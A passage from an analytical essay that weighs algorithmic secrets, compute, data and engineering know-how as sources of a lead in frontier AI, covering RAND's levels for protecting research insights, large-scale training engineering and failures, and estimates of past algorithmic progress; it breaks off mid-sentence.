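A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a company can watch for transfers of that size. But a few lines of code might take up 300 bytes, and a person can remember them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect. The first is its size, since a custom training system of tens of thousands of lines is much harder to steal than a short trick. The second is how many people need the insight for their work. The third is where it exists, since code, documents and memory all need different protection. The fourth is whether outsiders can infer it from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in a model's behavior, whereas anyone could see that o1 reasoned at length before answering.

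The most valuable insights can be hard to protect. Participants in RAND's workshop remarked that the Transformer's attention mechanism could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They worried less about hacking than about employees who say too much, staff who leave, and recruits who also work for someone else. Some also counted knowledge of what doesn't work as an insight. That knowledge is especially easy to pass on, because a brief remark that an approach failed can save a competitor months.

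Aschenbrenner gives a historical example of such knowledge. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and, under pressure from Leo Szilard, reluctantly left the result unpublished. The secret was a single number, and it only had to be kept for a few years. The German physicist Walther Bothe later made the same measurement, got it wrong and ruled graphite out, and the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner says this doomed the German bomb, though historians disagree about how much the error mattered.

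### Five levels of protection

RAND's framework describes what a company would probably have to do to protect an insight against a given attacker, and leaves the company to decide whether the insight is worth that effort. Each level of the framework includes the measures of the levels below it, as well as RAND's earlier measures for protecting model weights.

| Level | Attacker | Main additions |
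|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Basic monitoring of devices and networks |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Sharing on a need-to-know basis, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, an insider-threat program, no personal devices |
| 4 | A state team of 100 with a year and $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, networks cut off from the internet, strict travel rules |
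| 5 | A state team of 1,000 with several years and $1 billion | Staff confined to one compartment, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

Even at level 5 the study promises only a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" operations of that size.

The first two levels are ordinary good practice, and defense contractors already work with something like the third. For weights, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls that a company could introduce in six to 12 months. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings for running finished models at level 5, the top level, with fixed software, few connections and restricted access. A finished model can run under those conditions, but research is much harder, because researchers have to change the software all the time and talk to each other about it.

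The central measure is compartmentalization, which means dividing the secrets so that few people know all of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an invented company whose training recipe saves hundreds of millions of dollars in compute. Dr. Chen, who selects the company's training data, needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of text.

With no compartments, when an employee asks about the recipe, a colleague pastes all of it into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At level 2, the head of the recipe team sends her a summary that answers her question. At level 3, each team's secrets have a codeword and a list of authorized people, and the summary passes through a channel that records every transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify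 it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes on her question, and two people deliver the answer on a storage device at an agreed place.

A thief who gets everything Dr. Chen has would learn less at each level. Dr. Chen also learns less, and more slowly. Someone who could see both the recipe and the data might notice an improvement that neither team would find alone, so the company's secrecy may lead to fewer discoveries.

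The levels are based on expert judgment. Twenty people took part in May 2025, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco and ten by completing worksheets. The researchers interviewed eight experts at greater length. The participants judged which attacks were feasible for each kind of attacker and which measures would stop them, and the researchers adjusted the levels where protection seemed too weak or too strong. Most of the participants worked in security. The study lists one expert in AI research and one in AI safety, so it is better evidence about how secrets leak than about which ones matter.

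The experts agreed on the basic measures, on compartments and on the danger from insiders. They disagreed about measures that slow research down and about expensive physical protection, such as soundproofed and radio-shielded rooms. Those from the intelligence world mostly considered such protection essential against a hostile state, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that it was worth the money. Neither side denied that strong security was expensive or that it was needed against strong attackers. They differed on whether it was worthwhile, which depends on how valuable the secrets are, and the study leaves that question to the companies.

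### Whether a secret has to last

People who think the algorithm is essentially public can use much of this to argue against the idea of valuable secrets. If the best insights are short, widely known inside the company and easy to pass on, they will leak in a way that chips can't, and a secret that a company can't keep is a poor basis for a lead. Competitors may also discover the same method independently, or do without it by training on the better model's outputs, a practice known as distillation. A company could therefore lose part of its lead even if all its code stayed secret. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defenses alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distill.

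The best answer is that secrets lasting only six months can still be worth a lot, because a company that keeps finding new ones keeps its lead. Suppose a competitor learns each of the company's methods six months late, while the company finds new ones at the pace Aschenbrenner assumed. The competitor then always trails by a factor of 1.8, and has to spend nearly $800 million more to match a $1 billion model on the day it appears.

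Whether a lead of a few months matters for more than money depends on what one expects AI to do. Aschenbrenner believes that AI will soon automate AI research, after which a lead of even a few months could bring a decisive military advantage. But he also says that a lead of one or two months would leave no time to make the technology safe, and that the United States needs one or two years. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want to extend the American lead over China to gain time for managing risks. On this view, a secret is useful for as long as it delays a competitor. Controls on hardware are also useful for the delay they cause. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, finds that export controls can delay the spread of the technology but may not contain it permanently.

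A company's six-month lead in algorithms matters less when its competitor has more chips, since 1.8 times the compute would cancel it. If the competitor has fewer chips, the two disadvantages multiply. With a third of the compute and methods that are six months old, it has less than a fifth of the company's effective compute. People who favor export controls therefore have a reason to care about algorithmic secrets too, and Amodei asked the White House for help with both.

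## The view that the scarce input is the know-how to train at scale

On the third view, anyone can read about the algorithm and quite a few companies can afford the chips, but few teams know how to get a good model out of them. A competitor with a company's methods and just as many chips would still need people who could keep the two working together for months. Buchanan's triad leaves this ability out. Raffel (2025), in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, gives engineering its own camp beside architecture, pretraining data, post-training and prompting.

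### What "just efficiency" amounts to

Karpathy called everything outside his 200-line microgpt "just efficiency". Suppose a training run takes 10¹⁹ FLOP, a quarter of what nanochat's first run took. Plain Python manages perhaps 10⁷ operations a second, because the interpreter does a lot of bookkeeping for each multiplication, so the run would take 10¹² seconds, or about 30,000 years. A modern accelerator that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second is 40 million times as fast and would finish in about seven hours.

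Most of this factor is easy to get, because PyTorch and Nvidia's libraries already spread matrix operations over the chip's thousands of arithmetic units, but those units are often idle. An H100 can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format BF16, so the speed assumed here is about 40 percent of its peak. Engineers call this percentage the model FLOP utilization, or MFU. It is the training compute, C = 6ND, divided by the compute the chips could have done in the same time at full speed.

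A chip's top speed depends on the number format. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory each number takes up and roughly doubles the top speed, but it makes rounding errors worse. Even in BF16, a 16-bit format, 256 + 1 comes out as 256, because the format has too few digits for 257. A program that used it to add up thousands of small gradients would lose many of them. Meta's engineers therefore kept these totals in 32 bits when they trained a model with 405 billion parameters, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a compromise for part of its model, where the chips send gradients to each other in 16 bits, halving the traffic, and add them up in 32.

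Engineers also write their own kernels, which are programs that run on the accelerator. Ordinary attention over 8,192 tokens produces a table of about 67 million scores for each head, and the chip wastes time writing this table to its main memory and reading it back. FlashAttention, a kernel from 2022, avoids storing the whole table by computing the scores in blocks that fit into the chip's small, fast memory. It keeps a running maximum and a running total for the softmax, so its output matches that of ordinary attention apart from rounding.

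### Dividing the work among thousands of chips

At two bytes per parameter, the largest Llama 3 model takes up 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80. Training needs further memory for the gradients and for the optimizer's running averages. Meta combined four ways of dividing the work:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips different text and combines their gradients after every step.
- Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices, so that each chip does part of a multiplication.
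- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, which pass their results along like workers on an assembly line.
- Context parallelism divides long documents into segments.

All four make chips wait for each other. In a pipeline, for example, the last chip has nothing to do until the first piece of a batch reaches it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the idle time, as a fraction of the working time, as

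(P − 1)/(VM),

where P is the number of stages that work in parallel, M the number of pieces in a batch, and V the number of separate groups of layers at each stage. With 8 stages, 16 pieces and one group of layers per stage, the idle time is 44 percent of the working time. Four groups per stage would cut it to 11 percent, but the chips would then have to exchange results more often. Meta's engineers wrote software to predict the speed and memory use of different arrangements, and they reached an MFU of 38 to 43 percent.

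Mixture-of-experts models need less arithmetic but more communication. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, but each token uses only 49 billion of them, passing through six of 384 specialized sub-networks, or "experts", in a typical layer. Pretraining on 33 trillion tokens therefore took about 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual formula. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed 33 times as much. But the experts are on different chips, so tokens must be sent between chips in every layer.

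DeepSeek's engineers wrote a kernel that computes with some experts while it fetches the tokens for others. Whether this hides the travel time is a matter of arithmetic. For each token and expert, the chip does 6hd operations and moves 3h bytes, where h is the length of the token's list of numbers and d is the expert's inner width. If the chip does C operations and moves B bytes per second, the transfer takes no longer than the computation when

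C/B ≤ 6hd/3h = 2d.

In this model d is 3,072, so a chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second needs a connection of about 160 gigabytes a second. A faster connection brings little benefit. DeepSeek published the kernel, which was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good code without the overlap when used to run a finished model.

These gains have a ceiling, since no team can use more than 100 percent of its chips' capacity. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide based on training the open model SmolLM3, reports a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of about 30 percent. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) quotes a figure of 55 percent for ByteDance on 12,288 chips, which is less than twice as high. Utilization also depends on the model's design. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares four designs in real training runs, one of which got 1.2 times as much computation as another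 from the same hardware. If know-how meant only high utilization, it would be worth less than a good algorithmic secret. The larger risk is that a run fails, or that it uses the chips efficiently but produces a bad model.

### What goes wrong in a large run

Over 54 days of training, Meta's engineers counted 466 interruptions on a cluster of about 16,000 H100s. They had planned 47 of these. The other 419 were unexpected and occurred about once every three hours, and roughly 78 percent of them had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. A single failure can stop the whole job because all the chips have to finish a step before any can start the next.

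This rate is about one interruption per chip every six years. At that rate, a machine with eight chips would run for nearly nine months between interruptions, while a cluster of 100,000 would stop every half hour. Someone who has trained models only on a single machine may never have faced the problem.

Meta dealt with failures by regularly saving the state of the training and automating the restarts. Useful training took up more than 90 percent of the time, and people had to intervene significantly only three times. So a team that has built the right software can handle failures routinely.

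Faults that don't stop the run can do more damage. A chip may return wrong numbers without reporting an error, a fault that caused six of Meta's interruptions. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. On Aurora, an American supercomputer, faulty machines sometimes kept running but produced invalid values, which could spread to the model's parameters and saved copies. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes the remedy, in which software checks the loss and gradients on every chip and, if it finds invalid values, stops the run and swaps in a spare machine.

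Training can also become unstable even when the hardware works. DeepSeek's engineers saw sudden jumps in the loss while training V4. Going back to an earlier saved state helped only for a while. They traced the jumps to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the choice of experts seemed to make worse. They found two remedies. The first limits certain values inside the experts, some of them to between −10 and 10. The second chooses a token's experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters, so that the choice and the rest of the network don't change together. This makes a training step about 20 percent slower, so the software turns it on only after a jump. The engineers say they don't fully understand why either remedy works.

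But Meta saw few jumps in the loss when it trained Llama 3, which isn't a mixture-of-experts model, and never had to correct for divergence. The training text may also cause jumps. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early ones to passages with abnormally little variety, such as a single token repeated over and over.

SmolLM3 is a better example of know-how, because its makers described their mistakes. It has only 3 billion parameters, and an experienced team trained it on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 H100s for nearly a month. Training speed collapsed within hours of the launch. The text, at 24 terabytes, had overfilled the shared storage, so the team copied it to every machine. The speed kept dropping, because the program that supplied the text was building an index that grew with the planned length of the run. The fault had not appeared in short test runs. The replacement program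 read long files in order, so one bad file could fill a whole batch, and the team had to reshuffle the text.

After a trillion tokens, the model did worse on tests than its smaller predecessor had at the same stage, although the loss was falling normally. The engineers had already tested nearly everything else, so they suspected the code that split matrices between two chips. Both chips used the same random seed to set their starting parameters, so the two parts of a matrix began with correlated values. The team fixed this by adding the chip's number to the seed, then restarted training from the beginning.

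That repair can be described as briefly as any of the secrets Amodei had in mind, but it would be useless to a competitor whose code didn't have the same fault. Hugging Face benefited from being able to notice that something was wrong and narrow down the cause. DeepSeek's limit of 10, by contrast, may help anyone who trains a similar model. Know-how therefore includes some secrets that a person could pass on in a sentence, along with skills that are much harder to pass on.

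### Experiments and the cost of knowing what works

Teams learn much of this know-how by experiment. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations, which are smaller training runs that change one thing to measure its effect. The ablations and debugging took 161,280 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

At companies the balance tips much further towards experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the two Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI:

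| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending figures for the Chinese companies come from their stock-market filings. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by converting each released model's estimated training FLOP to dollars, using assumptions about chip utilization and hourly chip prices. The final runs' shares of spending are therefore uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train, and would be about 12 percent without it. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending.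 The money outside final runs also pays for synthetic training text and models that are never released. Even so, final runs account for well under half of the spending at all three companies.

Developing this know-how takes compute. Hugging Face found that researchers can safely rule out a change for a large model if it hurts a small one, but if it helps the small one, they need to test it for longer, preferably on a model close to the final size. Small tests can also undervalue some improvements, because their benefits grow with scale. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute outside its final runs in 2024, some 40 times as much as MiniMax did in the period covered by its figures. With that budget, OpenAI could test many more ideas, or test them on much larger models. Anything that limits a company's supply of chips therefore also limits how fast its researchers can learn.

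The same figures suggest that a competitor can get around the problem by learning from someone else what works, which lets it skip many of the experiments. Companies behind the frontier should therefore spend a larger share of their spending on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu rightly call the evidence inconclusive.

### Llama 4 and Grok

Meta had plenty of chips and text, and it had shown with Llama 3 that it could operate a large cluster. Yet Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers, and Meta postponed the largest version. It reorganized its AI work under Alexandr Wang and hired researchers from its competitors. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which closed the gap with the leading models in a single release, according to the testing service Artificial Analysis. The Decoder reported that the model still trailed on agent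 tasks, scoring 1,427 on one test of office work, compared with 1,676 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

Meta says that it rebuilt its pretraining software and recipe in nine months, and that the new recipe needs less than a tenth of the compute to match Llama 4 Maverick, the mid-sized model of the previous generation. If this is right, Meta's old recipe wasted far more compute than better hardware utilization could have saved. But the claim is Meta's own and rests on a curve fitted to small models. The case is good evidence that chips and experience in running them aren't enough. Meta credits the gain to architecture, optimization and data curation together, however, so the case doesn't show how much came from know-how rather than from better data or algorithms.

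Elon Musk's xAI was founded in July 2023 with neither a cluster nor a model. Hetzner (2024) reported in Fortune that it had brought its Colossus supercomputer online by early September 2024. A year later, its Grok 4 was among the leading models. A newcomer with enough money could thus catch up in about two years, which counts against the idea that know-how keeps newcomers out.

Later events favor the third view more. xAI acquired around 500,000 Nvidia chips, but The Information reported on an internal memo that put their model FLOPs utilization (MFU) at about 11 percent. If the chips were all alike, 500,000 of them at 11 percent would do about as much useful work as 134,000 at 41 percent, the MFU Meta reached on its full cluster. The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, since the memo's figure may include small experiments and reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume an MFU of at most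 20 percent for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time writing answers.

Musk then turned over Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 chips, to Anthropic, which uses it to run finished models. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the cluster's mixture of chip types made it a poor fit for training Grok. Mixing chips slows training because the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. But Grok may also have had too few users to need the capacity.

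The coding company Cursor trained one of its models on Colossus 2, the newer cluster, under an agreement with Musk's SpaceX. According to the newsletter article *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, Cursor offered data and intellectual property instead of rent for the compute, and SpaceX announced in June 2026 that it would buy Cursor. The exchange makes sense if Musk's companies had more chips than they could use well and were short of the other inputs, although the deal may have had other motives.

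### Hiring, publishing and automating know-how

One objection is that a company can hire people who already have the know-how. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in early 2021, and by December of that year they had trained a model with 52 billion parameters. Meta also recovered from Llama 4 within months of changing its team. These cases suggest that a rich company can acquire know-how even though it is scarce. However, the people it hires learned their trade on another developer's chips, and hiring them only moves existing experience between companies.

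Engineers also publish a good deal of their know-how. Besides the SmolLM3 guide, Hugging Face has released a free manual on training with many chips, which draws on more than 4,000 experiments, according to The Decoder. *What Broke & Why* (2026) records four failed attempts to combine 8-bit arithmetic with a mixture-of-experts model in reinforcement learning, so that readers needn't repeat them. By late 2025, 15 months after the Llama 3 report came out, Hugging Face thought that two or three people with enough compute could probably pretrain a similar model.

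People who think know-how stays scarce can reply that publications cover only part of it. Lewis Tunstall, who worked on SmolLM3, says that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper (Tunstall, in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*). The experiments behind the free manual used at most 512 chips, and its warning about 8-bit arithmetic applies to one combination of software. New chips and larger models bring new problems. Hugging Face calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that does so once a year, but a team needs chips to get that practice.

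AI systems may weaken this reply by supplying the practice themselves. Agents have already found about 20 improvements to nanochat, a much smaller program. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers. In one attempt, an agent using the smaller version of DeepSeek-V4 worked out why some substituted attention code was producing invalid losses, the kind of fault that can take an engineer days to diagnose. But its own time limit ended the comparison run after 205 steps, and it reported that it had failed to reproduce the result, having used 37 of the 96 chip-hours available. This was a single attempt by a model well short of the best, so it is weak evidence of what stronger agents can do. If agents become good at this work, a company could need fewer experienced engineers. It would still need compute for the agents' experiments, and the leading developers would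 probably benefit first, because they can use their newest models before anyone else.

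## How much of past progress came from each input

Each of the three views implies an explanation of why language models got better. Everyone agrees that a company training a model today with the methods of 2012 would lose a lot, which wouldn't be true if the algorithm hardly mattered. Estimates of the loss differ by several orders of magnitude, and most can't separate the effect of old methods from that of old data.

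### The 22,000-fold gain

Most of the debate goes back to a finding in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. The finding is based on results for 231 models tested on the same few bodies of text.

They started from a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

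L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict text. The other two terms shrink as the model and the text grow. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year, so that D tokens in year Y do the work of

D × e^(r(Y − Y₀))

tokens in some base year Y₀. If r is 0.7, for example, a token is worth twice as much as it was a year earlier. Parameters have a growth rate of their own, and the two rates together give the fall in required compute.

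From 2014 to 2023 the gain compounds to about 22,000-fold, while the compute developers actually used grew about a million-fold. (Later papers often give the period as 2012 to 2023.) Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation. They didn't observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and a small error in the halving time becomes a large error in the total over nine years. Their 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, allows any total from about 190-fold to 17-million-fold.

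They also divided the credit for lower losses using Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which one could add the inputs. Larger models and more text got 60 to 95 percent of the credit, and better methods got 5 to 40 percent. Better methods got about a third of the credit for the step from a 2012 network to a 2018 Transformer, but only 7 percent for the step from that Transformer to GPT-3, which is mostly a much larger version of the same design.

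None of this separates the algorithm from the data, because the formula treats a better algorithm and cleaner text alike.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out a deeper problem with the formula, which assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good methods. Some have better methods than others, and developers probably decide how much text and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the developers with the best methods also use the most text, the regression attributes part of the methods' effect to the text and underestimates progress. If developers with better methods use less text because they need less, it overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year was estimated at 16.5 percent in a case of the first kind and 93 percent in a case of the second.

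The gap between two estimates of the exponent β hints at the size of the error. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, but the data from published models gave about 0.04. The estimated growth rate has β in its denominator, so Whitfill's first-pass guess is that the rate is about nine times too high. Because growth compounds, dividing the rate by nine shrinks the total by far more than a factor of nine. If the same correction applied to parameters and text, it would turn 22,000-fold into threefold. Whitfill doesn't go that far, and warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

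### Higher estimates, no more certain

Later researchers mostly measure capability instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model of capability K scores

σ(s(K − H))

on a benchmark of difficulty H, where s is how sharply scores rise with capability and σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). On their scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 would score 31 percent and GPT-5 79 percent. With every model on one scale, they could ask how much less compute later models needed for the same capability.

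Epoch AI's essay on the subject lists their answers beside two other estimates from 2025. One is by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and the other by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
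| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-, 10- or 20-fold, depending on the method | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are so wide partly because few models have both a known training compute and comparable scores. With so little data, a single pair of models can produce an absurd rate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Over a year, that rate would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

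Anson Ho, the first author of two of the estimates, guesses in the essay that the true rate is about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He finds this puzzling. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two algorithms don't look that different. He suspects that better data accounts for much of the gain, as the researcher Beren Millidge argues, and that a few changes to the algorithm became more valuable as compute grew. Experiments could test both ideas.

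### Taking the Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
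| Rotary encoding of token positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Rescaling numbers before each stage | Rescaling them after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

They also compared their Transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before 2017, which reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. With every modern component in place, the small Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Published estimates for better tokenizers, better datasets and mixture-of-experts designs raise the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

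Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain instead of 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that older components work less well in a new model than they did in an old one. A company therefore can't work out how far ahead it is by multiplying the gains it has measured for each of its unpublished improvements.

Most of the missing factor appeared when they varied the compute. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text and fitted curves to the best results. With 1.9 as the unavoidable part of the loss, the fits were

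LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093).

As compute grows, the Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's. To reach the same loss, an LSTM needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, this advantage rose from 7.9-fold in small runs to 29-fold in larger ones. A Transformer without the improvements made after 2017 had nearly the same exponent as the modern one, so those improvements seem to help by a similar factor at every scale.

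The other change whose value depends on scale is the correction of the 2020 rule for dividing compute between parameters and text. Under the old rule, a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP would train 1.2 trillion parameters on only 140 billion tokens. Olmo 3 used about the same compute to train 32 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues used the loss formula above to derive an equation for the gain from the correction. By that equation, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. It's unclear how many developers ever followed the old rule, so the real savings may have been smaller.

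They then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. The move from LSTMs to Transformers gives a factor of 352, the corrected rule 3.7 and all other changes 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) = 88 percent.

Two changes account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain. The total reconstructed gain is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, tokenizers and errors in their exponents may explain the gap.

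The errors in this estimate could be large. The models in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and all the final experiments together took three days on eight old chips. Epoch AI's essay calls the extrapolation from there to the frontier heroic, since it covers about five orders of magnitude. Even with the curves fixed to match the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be 485-fold if the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were 25 percent larger. (The essay also gives a total of over 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, which comes from an earlier version of the paper.)

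The comparison also depends on how well the LSTMs were tuned. One small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the settings an earlier paper recommended for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and 5.9 without dropout. On the fitted curve for LSTMs, that improvement is equivalent to using roughly eight times the compute, about as much as the small Transformer's entire advantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to tune Transformers and have mostly stopped working on LSTMs, so some of the Transformer's apparent advantage may come from knowing how to tune it better.

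The direction of the result is more secure than its size, and it changes how one should think about algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two simple models. Economists usually write capability as A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. An extreme alternative is

min(A, T) × T.

Suppose T stays at 100. In the usual model, raising A from 50 to 100 and then to 200 doubles capability each time. In the alternative, the first increase raises capability from 5,000 to 10,000 and the second adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithm. The paper calls the evidence against the usual model conclusive, which seems too strong for experiments of this size.

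All these totals use baselines that make them a poor measure of how much secrecy matters. The Transformer and the corrected rule have both been public for years. A 3,360-fold gain over an LSTM shows that the algorithm matters a great deal, but no competitor still uses LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the baseline matters with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained on more compute than the last. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about twofold.

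What a company can keep secret is its gain over the best published method. None of the estimates so far measures that.

### Crossing methods with datasets

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, an article for the Dwarkesh Podcast, varied the training text, which Gundlach and colleagues held fixed. They chose one published training method (architecture, optimizer and hyperparameters) and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using different combinations of method and dataset. The methods run from GPT-2 to Olmo 2. The datasets start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, and end with UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection selected using a trained classifier.

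Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They used budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and gave every model the same tokenizer. To calculate a gain, they took the 2019 version's score at a given budget and found the smallest budget at which the newer version matched it. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

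If the two gains multiplied, a model with both would be 44 times as efficient as one from 2019. Patel and Han measured the joint gain at 1.57-fold a year, which compounds over six years to

1.57⁶ ≈ 15.

The combined gain of 15-fold is about a third of what multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would predict. Gundlach and colleagues similarly got 7.9-fold where multiplication predicted 21.7. The credit each improvement gets therefore depends on which comes first. Switching to the 2025 data first gives a 12-fold gain, and the newer method then adds a factor of only about 1.25. If the newer method comes first, it gives 3.7-fold and the data then add a factor of about 4. Data contribute more in either order, but the 15-fold gain can't be divided between data and method in the ratio 12.0 to 3.7.

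Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. They base this on a regression over the 49 combinations of method and dataset at one budget, 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, where adding one number for the method and one for the dataset explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. But the regression is on test scores, and gains in score can add up without the compute savings multiplying.

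The compute savings from two improvements may not multiply even when their score gains add exactly. Suppose, as an invented example, that newer data add 4 points at a given budget, a newer method adds 2, and both together add 6. If cutting compute to a tenth always lowers the score by 4 points, matching the old score takes 10 times less compute with the data, 3.2 times less with the method and 32 times less with both, so the savings multiply. But if a model with both improvements loses 5 points for each such cut, perhaps because it starts from a higher score, the combined saving is only 16-fold, half of what multiplying the separate savings would predict.

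Noise may also explain some of the difference. Each of the 49 combinations was trained only once, and an 88 percent fit across the whole grid is compatible with a sizable shortfall where the newest method meets the newest data. Whatever the cause, "independent" here shouldn't be taken to mean that the two gains can be multiplied.

The result may not hold for big models. The largest budget tested was smaller than that of nanochat's first run, and Patel and Han give reasons to expect a different balance at the frontier. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality than with many passes over a small, clean set. Much research on methods has also gone into keeping large runs stable and fast, which doesn't help a run that would have been stable anyway. Patel and Han give FlashAttention no credit, for instance,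 because it saves time but not FLOP.

The tests also favor some datasets over others. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, but training on patents would hardly improve a model's score on multiple-choice questions in English.

The experiment is the best support so far for the claim that data matter more than the algorithm, at least at small scale. It gives much less direct support to the claim that the secrets lie in the data, because everything in it was public. Most of the datasets are different selections from the same web crawl, so the improvement came largely from better ways of choosing text, and a company could keep such a method secret just as it could keep an optimizer secret.

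### Comparing companies

Mertens and colleagues come closest to asking about secrets, because their regression has a term for each major developer. For model i, released in period t by developer j, with training compute c and a share y of correct answers (after a correction for guessing), they estimate

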